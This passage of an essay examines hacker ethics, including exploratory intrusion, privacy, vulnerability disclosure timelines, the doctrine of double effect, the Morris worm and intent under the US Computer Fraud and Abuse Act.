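The points about learning give people a reason to explore, while the points about damage and privacy are supposed to show that there is no reason against it. If exploring wrongs nobody, the value of learning hardly matters, and Corley with his voicemail list is as innocent as any future engineer. But if it wrongs somebody, even slightly, the learning has to make up for that, and it matters whether the hacker could have learned the same thing another way.

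### A router, a voicemail line and a company's computer

Suppose a woman buys a second-hand router, examines it and finds that it accepts a secret password the manufacturer left in the software. All the premises hold, and if she ruins the router, the loss is her own. But owning the router does not settle every moral question. If the previous owner's details are still in its memory, reading them is like reading letters left in the drawer of a second-hand desk. The password also probably opens every other router of the same model, and she does not own those.

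Corley's voicemail system is a harder case. Anyone could call the service and press the buttons he pressed. Schneier's *Debating Full Disclosure* quotes the lawyer Jennifer Granick, from a 2007 magazine article, describing the same difficulty with websites. She says visitors have implied permission to use a site, because the internet could not work if people had to ask every time. But it is unclear what follows when someone uses a site in a way "that's possible but that the owner didn't intend".

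The argument covers everything a visitor might try only if opening a service to the public gives people permission to use it in any way it will respond to, which seems too strong. Opening a shop to the public does not give customers permission to look round the storeroom, even if somebody left the door unlocked. It is more plausible that people may experiment with a public service if they do not burden it or use it to reach other people's information. This would permit typing nonsense into the pharmacy's chatbot to see what happens, but not typing in strangers' order numbers. Corley's list is somewhere in between. It revealed only which mailboxes were in use, but someone who wanted to guess their passwords would need to know that first.

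Exploring a company's closed computer is the hardest case to defend. The explorer neither owns the computer nor was invited to use it, so anyone defending the exploration has to show that the owner has no right to keep out a careful visitor.

Critics usually compare such a visit to burglary. The hackers told Denning that the comparison fails because burglars come to steal and often break things, whereas a hacker comes to learn and leaves the files he copies in place. This is a fair point about theft, but it does not address entering without permission. A stranger who lets himself into a house and photographs the family's letters has still intruded, even though he has taken nothing. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, said in a lecture that Taylor quotes that breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the neighbour's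 door is unlocked.

*Computer Hacking and Ethics* (Harvey, 1985) makes a better comparison, between hackers and teenagers who hot-wire a car for a joyride. The teenagers can also say sincerely that they did no harm because the owner got the car back. Brian Harvey, who taught high school computing and later worked at Berkeley, replies that they overlook the owner's fear, anger and lost sense of safety. The comparison also works against the hackers' point about idle computer time, since a parked car is idle too.

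Joyriding is an imperfect analogy for using someone else's computer without permission. A joyrider deprives the owner of the car for an evening and may crash it, but someone who uses a computer at night may deprive nobody of anything, so it is unclear whether there is any loss.

Even an intruder who changes nothing usually makes work for a system's owner if the owner notices. Richard Pethia of CERT, an emergency response team for computer break-ins, told Denning that hackers seldom caused malicious damage. But administrators had to make sure, because they couldn't tell a harmless intruder from a vandal. CERT advised them to reload their software from secure backups and change every password, in case the intruder had left a hidden way back in. Denning says in her postscript that a system might be down for more than a day, and that one university needed a full-time employee just to respond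 to intruders.

Hackers replied that the blame lay with owners who had not secured their systems. One said he got into 10 to 15 per cent of the systems he tried, spending no more than an hour on each. Denning answers in the postscript that security competes with cost, ease of use and a system's other purposes, and that people who carry out an attack are responsible for it, just as robbers are. An owner can be at fault for carelessness and an intruder for breaking in, but the owner's carelessness does not show that careful exploration harms nobody.

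A visitor whom nobody ever notices might still do no harm. But this defence depends on not getting caught, which is an odd basis for innocence, and the visitor must also be right that he broke nothing on a system he was only beginning to understand. If he is right, the remaining question is whether owners may refuse entry even when it would do them no harm. People generally think they may refuse entry to their homes even then. Someone might deny this for a corporation's spare machine, but he would have to argue for that separately, because neither the value of curiosity nor the harmlessness of copying supports it. In *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1990), the computer scientist Eugene Spafford accepts break-ins only in extreme situations, such as a life-critical emergency.

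### Looking without touching

Johnson objects that invading someone's privacy is harmful even when the hacker does no other apparent harm, according to Kimberly Beuther's summary of a chapter in Johnson's 2001 textbook (included in Pecorino's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*). If a stranger reads a patient's prescription, the patient has lost some privacy even if the stranger leaves the file unchanged.

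Denning's hackers would have agreed, which is why they said that personal files were off limits. Hans Huebner, a German hacker known as Pengo, wrote that he was interested in computers and not in the data on their disks. But an explorer often cannot tell whether a file is private until he has opened it. The people whose data it is also have no say in which files he treats as off limits, and they cannot check that he leaves those files alone.

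Denning cites a different reply from Corley, who edited the hacker magazine *2600* under the pen name Emmanuel Goldstein. He argued that thousands of people could already look at credit reports and government files legally, so these invasions of privacy had begun before any hacker got in. That may be a good reason to restrict access to credit files, but it does not entitle hackers to read them too.

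Johnson's privacy objection is convincing wherever a system holds personal data. Some closed systems, such as a computer that runs the lights in a car park, hold none, and for these she has to rely on an argument about property. In the encyclopedia entry, she argues that once the law has given computer users rights and responsibilities, breaking that law is "prima facie harmful", meaning harmful unless something outweighs it.

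This is less convincing, because the hackers' complaint was that the law had allocated the rights badly. Denning notes that states such as California only later extended their early computer crime laws to non-malicious break-ins. It is hard to believe that the amendment changed whether a quiet look round the car park's computer harmed its owner. Johnson accepts that people may sometimes break a bad law, as in civil disobedience, but she thinks very little cracking fits that description.

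### Learning by lawful means

A hacker might argue that he had no other way to learn, even if exploring a closed system wrongs its owner a little. According to Beuther's summary, Johnson replies that the risks to other people outweigh the benefit to the hacker. For example, an intruder might slow down a system that holds medical information when someone urgently needs that information.

Harvey took the complaint about learning more seriously. He thought the machines and programming languages available to most young people in 1985 were too weak for challenging intellectual work. Professionals had powerful computers and free electronic mail, partly at taxpayers' expense, and he was not surprised that teenagers wanted them too. For many teenagers, learning lawfully meant waiting until university. Pengo could not afford his own computer and wrote that waiting "was just not the thing I was keen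 on".

Harvey wanted adults to give young people access to real machines, but he did not conclude that they could take it without permission. He compared giving them access to teaching karate, where children learn a dangerous skill along with the discipline to control it. The pupils know that adults are trusting them with something important, and try to deserve that trust. He also described the "tourist" policy at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, under which anyone could have an account if someone there agreed to mentor them.

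According to Denning, he had run a similar programme himself from 1979 to 1982 at a public high school in Massachusetts, where students and teachers administered a powerful shared PDP-11/70 computer. Students with the skill to steal passwords had a reason not to, because they wanted their colleagues to trust them with full control of the system. Stallman and another programmer, Geoff Goodfellow, said that they had given hackers accounts on their own systems and that nobody had abused them. All this is testimony from people who believed in the idea, with no comparison group. It does fit what Denning heard from hackers who had given up breaking in, who said they had stopped when they got involved in other work.

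Harvey also thought that breaking into systems by hunting for passwords gave teenagers "a bag of isolated tricks" and no real insight into computer science. This is probably unfair to the best of them, since Denning found that many hackers knew a good deal about operating systems, networks and cryptography.

The plea has become much weaker since then. A cheap laptop can now run the kind of operating system that Pengo had to find on other people's networks, and its owner can attack it without affecting anyone else. She still cannot learn at home whether a particular company's system is secure, but wanting to know that is a wish to test somebody else's security rather than to educate herself. Even in 1990, some people thought that hackers should do such testing by invitation. Denning asked some of the hackers she interviewed whether they would like a game in which owners invited them to break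 in and leave a calling card with their name and method, in return for points. Most were interested, although one said he would rather have money than points.

### What may a finder do with a flaw?

The woman with the router did nothing wrong by finding the manufacturer's password, but that does not settle whether she should publish it. If she posts it online, some owners will disconnect their routers, and some attackers will use it to break into other people's networks.

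Locksmiths argued about this long before programmers did. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) reports that many well-meaning people thought public discussion of weak locks would teach others to be dishonest. It calls this a fallacy, arguing that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more about lockpicking than anyone could teach them.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a security flaw for everyone, including the manufacturer and attackers. The alternative is to tell the manufacturer first, which is called coordinated disclosure and which many people used to call responsible disclosure. According to an essay that the mailing list Information Security News carried in November 2001, both sides want to minimize the "window of exposure", the area under a graph of a flaw's danger over time. Secrecy keeps the danger low at first but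 may make it last longer.

The case against publishing everything had some strong evidence in 2001, after a series of worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) had caused damage around the world. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) observed that all five worms he named exploited flaws for which step-by-step instructions had already been published. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre, so he had an interest in the matter, but the copied file names are hard to explain unless the worms' writers used the instructions. He argued that administrators do not need the instructions to install a repair, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.

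His evidence does not show that secrecy would have prevented the worms. By his own account, patches had been available for up to a year, but few people had installed them. Someone could perhaps have worked out an attack from a patch, although that would have taken more skill.

Schneier, by contrast, argued in 2007 that flaws mostly hurt a company's customers, so the company treats them as a public relations problem and hurries to fix them only when the publicity is bad. He recalled that companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details, and repaired them only after full publication.

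Culp and Schneier disagreed less than it seems. Culp was happy for researchers to announce which products a flaw affected and how to protect them, once the manufacturer had a repair. Schneier thought it was a good idea to tell the manufacturer privately first, provided the researcher could still threaten to publish. They disagreed about publishing working instructions for exploiting a flaw and about manufacturers who do nothing. Schneier has the stronger argument on the second point, because Culp's procedure has the researcher wait indefinitely for the repair. Bambenek, a security instructor, points out another drawback of waiting, which is that nobody else can develop ways to detect an attack while the manufacturer works in private.

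The usual compromise is for the researcher to report the flaw privately and publish it after a fixed time. In 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began giving manufacturers 90 days to repair a flaw and customers a further 30 to install the repair. In November 2026 the team decided that this was too slow and dropped the extra 30 days. It will now publish 90 days after its report, even if there is no repair. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that AI models have made it more likely that several people, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

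Three days later the AI company Anthropic announced a similar change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. Anthropic says the old norms assumed that two people were unlikely to find the same bug independently, but it now sees this happening more often.

This is the locksmiths' argument with better evidence, since a secret that others will soon discover protects nobody for long. But AI also strengthens Culp's worry. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable to assume they do it instantly. Publishing a flaw or releasing its patch is therefore more dangerous for anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

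The two organisations draw different conclusions from this. Project Zero thinks a quiet period after a repair gives a false sense of secrecy and has abolished it. Anthropic has kept one, but will now wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. Project Zero's view seems right about skilled attackers with good models. A delay may still hinder people who can only copy published code, like those who wrote the 2001 worms, if many of them are left.

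Short deadlines also put pressure on the people who make the repairs. Manufacturers told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose customers to unfixed flaws, and that staff might fix a minor bug with a deadline before a serious one without. Some companies might give up on meeting the limit. Project Zero is phasing in the change for these reasons. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for flaws that are slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure, and will agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox (2026) of the software company Red Hat argues more broadly that the speed of AI is no reason to abandon a process that depends on people and trust.

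## Does intent decide whether an intrusion is wrong?

Someone who accepts that even careful exploration can wrong an owner may still think the explorer's motive matters most. Two invented break-ins seem to support this view. One night, a hospital porter logs in with a password he has watched a doctor type and opens a famous actor's medical record. In the first version, he means to sell it to a newspaper. In the second, the actor is unconscious in the hospital, nobody with access is answering the phone, and the porter wants to find out which drugs might kill him. Most people would call the porter a thief in the first case and thank him in the second, even though his keystrokes were identical.

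However, the two stories also differ in whether the actor is in danger. Suppose instead that the actor is unconscious and the porter opens the record only to sell it. A nurse passing behind him sees an allergy warning on the screen and saves the actor's life. Selling the record would be wrong, but somebody needed to open it. Now suppose the porter opens the record because he sincerely believes the actor is dying, when the actor is only asleep. The porter means well, but he has read a stranger's medical record unnecessarily.

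Philosophers disagree about whether a mistake like the porter's leaves him justified or merely excused. Under what Saemi (2009) calls an objective theory of justification, an act is justified only if there actually is a reason for it, so the porter has at best an excuse. Subjectivists, who care more about how things looked to him, tend to think intention can affect whether an act is permissible.

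### Double effect

McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that most moral philosophers agreed with the subjectivists about intention until about forty years earlier. The traditional statement of the subjectivists' view is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the usual example, one bomber pilot attacks a weapons factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, and another kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the first raid is permissible.

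The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, and quotes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan with four conditions. An act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

1. the act is in itself good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
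4. there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

According to the encyclopedia's entry, a plausible version also requires people to minimize the harm and look for less harmful alternatives.

Philosophers developed the doctrine of double effect mainly for cases of killing, but it can be applied to smaller harms. Suppose an intruder wants a company to improve its security. If he shuts down its sales system for an afternoon so that the managers feel the loss and act, the harm is his means, which the doctrine rules out. He could instead enter quietly and send the company a list of its flaws, knowing that its technicians will spend the weekend checking everything he touched. Their lost weekend would be a side effect, because his plan doesn't depend on it.

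Even so, the quiet intruder needs a serious enough reason and no less harmful alternative, and often he could have reported the flaw without going in. He must also show that entering without permission is at least morally neutral in itself, which his critics deny. Good intent is therefore only one of several requirements, even under a doctrine that takes intent very seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a common misreading to think that a harm is permissible just because nobody intended it.

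The entry also describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. An administrator who already dislikes hackers may therefore sincerely believe that the intruder meant to ruin his weekend. He can't use that belief to support his moral verdict if it comes partly from the verdict itself.

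### Thomson's doctor and Scanlon's prime minister

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson rejects the doctrine. She imagines a doctor who dislikes a dying patient. The patient, who is in great pain, wants a drug that will relieve it but will also kill him. The doctor injects the drug and relishes the thought that this will be the last of him. Her motive is vile, but Thomson does not think this makes the injection impermissible, or that the patient should have to wait until a kinder doctor comes on duty. Thomson thinks people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it shows that the person who did it is bad.

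T. M. Scanlon develops a similar view in *Intention and Permissibility*, a pair of papers by him and Jonathan Dancy. A military commander describes a planned raid on a weapons factory to the prime minister and asks whether it would be permissible. The answer depends on whether the factory is a proper military target, how many people are likely to die and what precautions the pilots will take. It would be odd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander would intend the civilian deaths. Bombing civilians to lower morale is wrong, in Scanlon's view, because civilians are not a military target and so nothing justifies killing them. A pilot who thinks that lower morale justifies it is reasoning badly, but that is not what makes the raid wrong.

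In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, a review of Scanlon's later book on the subject, Lillehammer (2010) describes this as the difference between the "deliberative" question of whether someone may do something and the "critical" question of how he decided to do it. The porter at the keyboard needs an answer to the deliberative question. A sensible colleague would ask whether the actor is really unconscious and whether the porter has tried the doctor on call. Telling the porter to examine his motives would only waste time. The next morning, the hospital may well ask what he was after, because it wants to know what sort of person it employs.

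On this view, the student who reads ten strangers' orders through the pharmacy's chatbot to give a warning is a much better person than one who reads them to sell the addresses. But she has no more right to read them, because the strangers' privacy counts equally against both.

Scanlon accepts that intent sometimes affects permissibility indirectly, partly because it helps to predict what someone will do next. An intruder who wants to sell records will probably copy them, so an owner who catches him at the first screen has good reason to care about his plans.

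Intent also matters because people often give permission based on what they assume about another person's aims. Scanlon imagines explaining his election strategy to a close friend who secretly intends to run for the same office. She wrongs him by letting him go on, because he would not be telling her this if he knew. A penetration tester who plans from the start to keep one flaw back and sell it abuses his client's trust in the same way from the first day, even if the contract allows every command he types that day. This is a good reason for owners to ask about intent before they let a tester in, but it does not excuse an intruder who never had permission.

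Some critics think intent matters more directly than this. Lillehammer imagines telling a man's friends, in front of him, about his disastrous audition for a talent contest, purely to humiliate him. The story is true and would have come out anyway. Lillehammer thinks the aim is part of what makes the act what it is, and that calling it deliberate humiliation is enough to explain why it is wrong. A security researcher could do something similar by choosing the day of a junior programmer's first big presentation to publish a flaw in her work, even if he was otherwise free to publish it.

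Lillehammer's example is persuasive, but it shows only how a bad aim could make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Defending the hacker ethic requires showing the reverse, that a good aim can make an otherwise impermissible entry permissible. The doctrine of double effect does not support this either, since good intent is only one of its conditions. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) argues that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding of the doctrine and that a better formulation avoids it. Even if FitzPatrick is right, the intruder still has to show that the entry was acceptable in itself and that the good it did justified the harm.

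### Spafford's test

Spafford proposes, as a first approximation, judging an act apart from its effects by asking whether it would seem sensible and proper if everyone did it. To show why good results are not enough, he imagines a government that picks a hundred smokers at random and beheads them on live television. Hundreds of thousands of other smokers might quit, and the policy might save far more lives than it took, but almost everyone would still condemn it. He adds that nobody can know all the results of an act beforehand. Even after a break-in, it is hard to tell whether tighter security was worth the trouble, or which improvements the break-in caused.

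Intruders commonly defend break-ins by saying that they expose weaknesses owners would otherwise ignore. Spafford replies that a person can report a flaw without exploiting it, just as nobody needs to burn down a shopping centre to draw attention to a fire hazard in one of the shops. Many owners also couldn't have fixed the problem themselves, because they had bought complete systems that the vendor maintained and couldn't afford custom repairs.

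Other intruders say they use only machines that would otherwise be idle. Spafford answers that owners keep spare capacity for sudden surges in demand, and that it might be difficult or impossible to remove many intruders in time. This is a good objection when there are many intruders, but a weak one when a single person logs in at night.

He is harshest about the excuse that intruders are learning. He teaches at a university, and says that looking through other people's files has almost nothing to do with an education in computing, which requires theory, design and critical feedback. He adds that learners cause accidents, and thinks most of the damage from computer viruses was unintended, caused by program faults and unexpected interactions.

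He also mentions people, more often in Europe, who say they break in to catch governments and companies misusing personal data. He accepts that such misuse happens but argues that break-ins make institutions more secretive, and that they have led to new criminal laws and no new laws on open records. He gives no example of an intruder who uncovered a serious abuse, which would be the hardest case for his argument.

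Spafford wants to set results aside, but he still relies on them a good deal, because asking what would happen if everyone did something is asking about results on a larger scale. The answer also depends on how one describes the act. Owners would have constant trouble if people broke into computers whenever they were curious, but hospitals would have very little if people did it only when a patient was dying and nobody was answering the phone. A defender of the hacker ethic can therefore include the purpose in the description of the act, which makes intent part of Spafford's test after all.

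### The medical emergency

Spafford discusses almost the same emergency as the porter's, in which the medical data needed to save a life are on a computer and nobody can find an authorised user. In his abstract, he treats a break-in in this case as ethical. But in the body of the paper he says that breaking in might well be the right thing to do, and that this "does not make the break-in ethical". The break-in is then a wrong committed to prevent a greater one, as in killing in self-defence.

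These statements conflict if "ethical" means the same thing in both. According to the abstract, the porter who saves the actor does nothing unethical, but according to the body of the paper, he does something unethical that he was right to do. If he did wrong, he owes the actor an apology afterwards for reading his record; otherwise, an explanation should be enough.

Scanlon's view that moral principles contain their own exceptions supports the abstract. On this view, anyone who understands the ban on killing already knows that it does not cover some acts of self-defence. Likewise, anyone who understands why strangers should stay out of medical records knows that it can be right to look when the patient will otherwise die. This seems to describe the porter better, since he would be puzzled to hear that he ought to feel guilty. On either view, the patient's need justifies the entry, not the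 porter's kindness. Spafford says he knows of no hacker who broke in for a reason like this.

### What a harmless intruder costs

Spafford's best argument starts from the problem that administrators cannot tell a harmless intruder from a vandal, which Pethia of CERT also described. So they "must fear the worst" and check everything. Asking the intruder doesn't help, because one who had done damage would also claim to have been just looking.

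Some invented figures show why this is reasonable. Suppose 95 in 100 intruders are harmless and the other five each cause $1,000,000 of damage if nobody checks. A full check costs $20,000 and prevents all the damage. A company finds traces of one intruder and cannot tell whether he was harmless. If it ignores him, its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000, so it should pay the $20,000 and check.

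Checking 100 intruders in this way costs the company $2,000,000, of which $1,900,000 is spent on harmless ones. Ignoring them all would lead to an expected loss of $5,000,000. The company would save money by trusting intruders only if more than 98 in 100 were harmless, because each check costs 2 per cent of the damage it prevents when an intruder is harmful.

A company that found a friendly note from an intruder could skip the check only if harmless intruders alone left such notes. Thieves would soon leave them too, because they are easy to write. Asking for permission beforehand works much better, because the company then knows who made the traces and can find out what that person did.

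The harmless intruder does not want the company to spend $20,000. But if he knows that owners check their systems after an intrusion, he foresees the cost and has to justify it as a side effect. A life in danger would easily justify it, but curiosity about how the company set up its computers probably would not.

He might reply that the five harmful intruders are to blame for the cost, and that he only happens to look like them. This is partly right, since nobody blames honest people for the price of locks. But someone who climbs into a closed bank at night to admire the vault has chosen to look like a robber, and could have asked for a tour. He has a better reply, but only if he reported how he got in. Others might have used the same hole before him, so the company needed to check anyway, and some of the $20,000 is the cost of having had the hole. This reply is weaker if he could have reported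 the hole without going in.

### Less blame for the same act

A defender of the hacker ethic could accept all this about permissibility and argue only that well-meaning intruders deserve less blame, which is much easier to defend. Lillehammer explains that, for Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that his reasons for acting show attitudes that damage his relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to him accordingly. An intruder who wanted to learn, like most of those Denning interviewed, shows much less objectionable attitudes than one who wanted to steal.

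But people also show how much they care about others by the risks they impose on them. If an intruder realises that he may crash a hospital's computer and carries on, he doesn't care enough about the patients, however much he wants to learn. That aim makes him less to blame for breaking in, but he is still to blame for putting the patients at risk.

The defender might add that many intruders were very young. Harvey points out that juveniles have their own courts because people think the young cannot form criminal intent in quite the way adults can. He quotes a 1983 newspaper report in which a hacker, asked when he first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, answered, "Once the FBI knocked on the door." The intruders' youth is a good reason for leniency, but it is hard to reconcile with a defence of hacking that relies on the hacker's own judgement about which systems he can safely enter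 and which files he should leave alone.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The Second Circuit wrote in *United States v. Morris* (1991), its ruling on his appeal, that he wanted to show how poor computer network security was.

Morris did not want the worm to crash anything. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each computer already had a copy, since several copies would slow the machine down and might eventually crash it. But he worried that administrators would protect their computers by programming them to falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He expected few repeat visits, and the worm would stop running whenever someone shut the computer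 down, which typically happened every week or two. The worm checked computers far more often than he had guessed. A machine that reported a copy seventy times would pick up about ten extra copies.

The worm got in through flaws in two common programs, one for email and one for looking up information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let some users move between computers without a password. Morris released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

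Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The press reported about 6,000. According to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1989), this figure reportedly came from taking an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines and applying that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

The same researcher put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, so the low end of that range must be too low if they counted correctly. According to *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989), a commission at Cornell considered an estimate of $96 million grossly exaggerated and self-serving. The Second Circuit put the cost at each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

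The worm destroyed no files and revealed no passwords. Most of the laboratories' losses were staff time, much like the invented company's losses from its checks. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files or secretly altered them, so administrators had good reason to take the worm seriously.

### What did Morris want?

Accounts of Morris's purpose differ. He testified at his trial that the worm was an experiment that got out of control because of a programming error (Roanoke Times, 1990). In 2008 he apologised and said he had been trying to estimate the size of the internet (Computer History Museum, *Robert T. Morris*). He declined an interview with the Cornell commission on his lawyer's advice. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission suspected he may have had no clear purpose, and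 that the worm was perhaps "the unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker completely absorbed with his creation".

He may have wanted both to test security and to count computers. Nobody in these accounts thinks he wanted to crash the network. The worm is therefore a good test of whether intent decides the matter, because its author had no malicious aim but did a great deal of harm.

The commission found that he had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the worm's design suggests that he was aware of it, since he had tried to stop copies from piling up. He then weakened this protection so that administrators could not use it to keep the worm out. The crashes were accidental, but they resulted from this attempt to get past the administrators.

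Morris's lawyers argued that he should not be punished because the worm had done good by exposing security flaws. The commission called any greater public awareness of security an accidental by-product, and said that society does not excuse burglary for making people more careful. Spafford thinks Morris could have told people about the flaws instead. Morris was well known and respected at some universities and companies, and only a month earlier he had reported a flaw in a file-transfer program, for which an official fix came out within weeks.

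The commission was more sympathetic, and said it was hard to fault Morris for keeping quiet about the flaws he had found. According to Meredith, it found that there were no clear rules for reporting flaws in Unix, the operating system the worm attacked, and that some people worried that reports would advertise a system's weaknesses. Users at major sites also told GAO that vendors were slow. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two flaws it had used. Spafford is probably right that people would have listened to Morris, but a less well-known student might have had more trouble. Even that student could have demonstrated the flaws on a few computers whose owners had agreed.

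The Morris worm was wrong under both the doctrine of double effect and Scanlon's view. Morris neither aimed to crash computers nor used the crashes as a means, but the worm was still wrong under double effect because he had a far less harmful alternative. For Scanlon, the owners had the same reasons to refuse the worm whether Morris wanted to count their computers or embarrass them.

### The sentence and the appeal

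In January 1990 Morris became the first person convicted under the 1986 version of the CFAA for breaking into a federal computer network and blocking its authorised users. The Roanoke Times reported that prosecutors had asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (Computer Underground Digest, 1990), Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer and fellow Cornell student who watched the hearing on 4 May, reports that the prosecutor said only that he hoped for some time in jail.

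Much of the hearing was about motive. The federal sentencing guidelines treated the offence as a crime of fraud and deceit, which pointed to about 21 months in prison, as far as Kestenbaum could remember. The defence objected that Morris had deceived nobody for money and that his crime was closer to destroying property. Judge Howard Munson decided that none of the guidelines fitted the case and sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Kestenbaum thought Morris was very unlikely to do it again and looked good beside the usual defendant, who might have earlier convictions or a history of violence or greed.

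Morris appealed against his conviction. The law punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby causes damage or prevents authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. He argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove that he meant to cause harm as well as to gain access. A congressional committee had described the offence as "malicious damage", which gave his argument some support.

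The Second Circuit disagreed in 1991. It compared the 1986 text with the 1984 version, in which Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access only. The court thought the word was meant to protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake. The government therefore had to prove that Morris meant to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to harm them.

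Morris also argued that he had only gone beyond the access he already had, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could legitimately send email to other computers. The judges replied that instead of using the email program to send or read mail, he had used a hole in it to get into computers where he had no account. The worm had also guessed passwords to get into others.

Another appeal court reached a similar result in 1996, in *United States v. Sablan*. Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that the court rejected the argument that the 1994 version of the same provision required intent to cause damage. Under the reasoning in Morris's case, the student who mistyped her order number would not be guilty, because she did not mean to open anyone else's record. If her ten later look-ups were unauthorised, they would still be intentional, even though she wanted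 to warn the pharmacy.

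## How computer crime law treats permission and intent

When the appeal court upheld Morris's conviction, it considered whether he had meant to enter other people's computers and whether he had permission, but not whether he had a good reason. Congress has since amended the CFAA several times but has never added a defence for someone who breaks in to learn or to help. Intent still matters in other ways, which vary by offence.

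### Reading without permission

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) is the broadest offence in the Act. In the official text on govinfo, it covers anyone who gets information from a "protected computer" by deliberately entering a computer without permission, or by going beyond the permission they have, which the Act calls exceeding authorised access. Reading information on the screen counts as obtaining it. The Act's definition of a protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers nearly every computer on the internet, whether or not it is behind a password.

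Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the person got in on purpose, lacked permission and saw some information. They do not have to prove that he damaged anything or planned to use what he read. So someone who guesses a stranger's password only to warn him that it is weak can still commit the offence.

The purpose of a break-in can affect the sentence, though a good purpose does not excuse the offence. A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

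This seems deliberate, because Congress wrote purpose into other parts of the Act. The fraud provision, section 1030(a)(4), applies only to people who act "with intent to defraud". The Act also exempts authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no similar exemption for researchers.

### Causing damage

Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences of causing damage, which the Act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The offences differ in the state of mind they require. Suppose a man interferes with a clinic's appointment server.

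**(a)(5)(A), intentional damage.** He intentionally deletes next week's appointments by sending a command. The offence, as worded in the U.S. Code (2008), requires him to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The damage has to be unauthorised, but the access does not, so a receptionist with a valid login could commit this offence too.

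**Subsection (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage.** For example, a hacker guesses a password and scans the server for flaws, knowing that old machines often crash under such a scan. He hopes this one won't, but it does. Prosecutors must prove that he intentionally entered without permission and was reckless about the damage. This offence fits the Morris worm best.

Under § 1030(a)(5)(C) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission can be guilty of causing damage he could not have foreseen. Suppose he guesses the password to a clinic's server and runs a command that any expert would have thought harmless. The server freezes for a day, and the clinic pays a technician to restore it. The offense requires that he entered without permission on purpose and that the clinic suffered both damage and loss, which means reasonable costs such as the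 technician's bill.

The maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years for intentional damage, five for reckless damage and one for damage without fault. The two higher maximums apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as a loss of $5,000 within a year. An older version of the law, in the Legal Information Institute's *18 USC 1030*, required such a harm for conviction of any of the three offences. In 2008 Congress limited this requirement to the heavier sentences.

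"Intentional damage" can include a deliberate change to data by someone who meant no harm. The student who changed a stranger's delivery address meant to change the record, though she did not want anyone's medicine to go to the wrong address. If her false entry impaired the integrity of the pharmacy's data, a prosecutor could argue that she violated (a)(5)(A), the most serious of the three. The fact that she meant the patient no harm would then matter only at sentencing.

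### The sergeant and the licence plate

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia. An acquaintance who was secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate in a law enforcement database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), he was allowed to use the database "only for law enforcement purposes". A jury convicted him under section 1030(a)(2).

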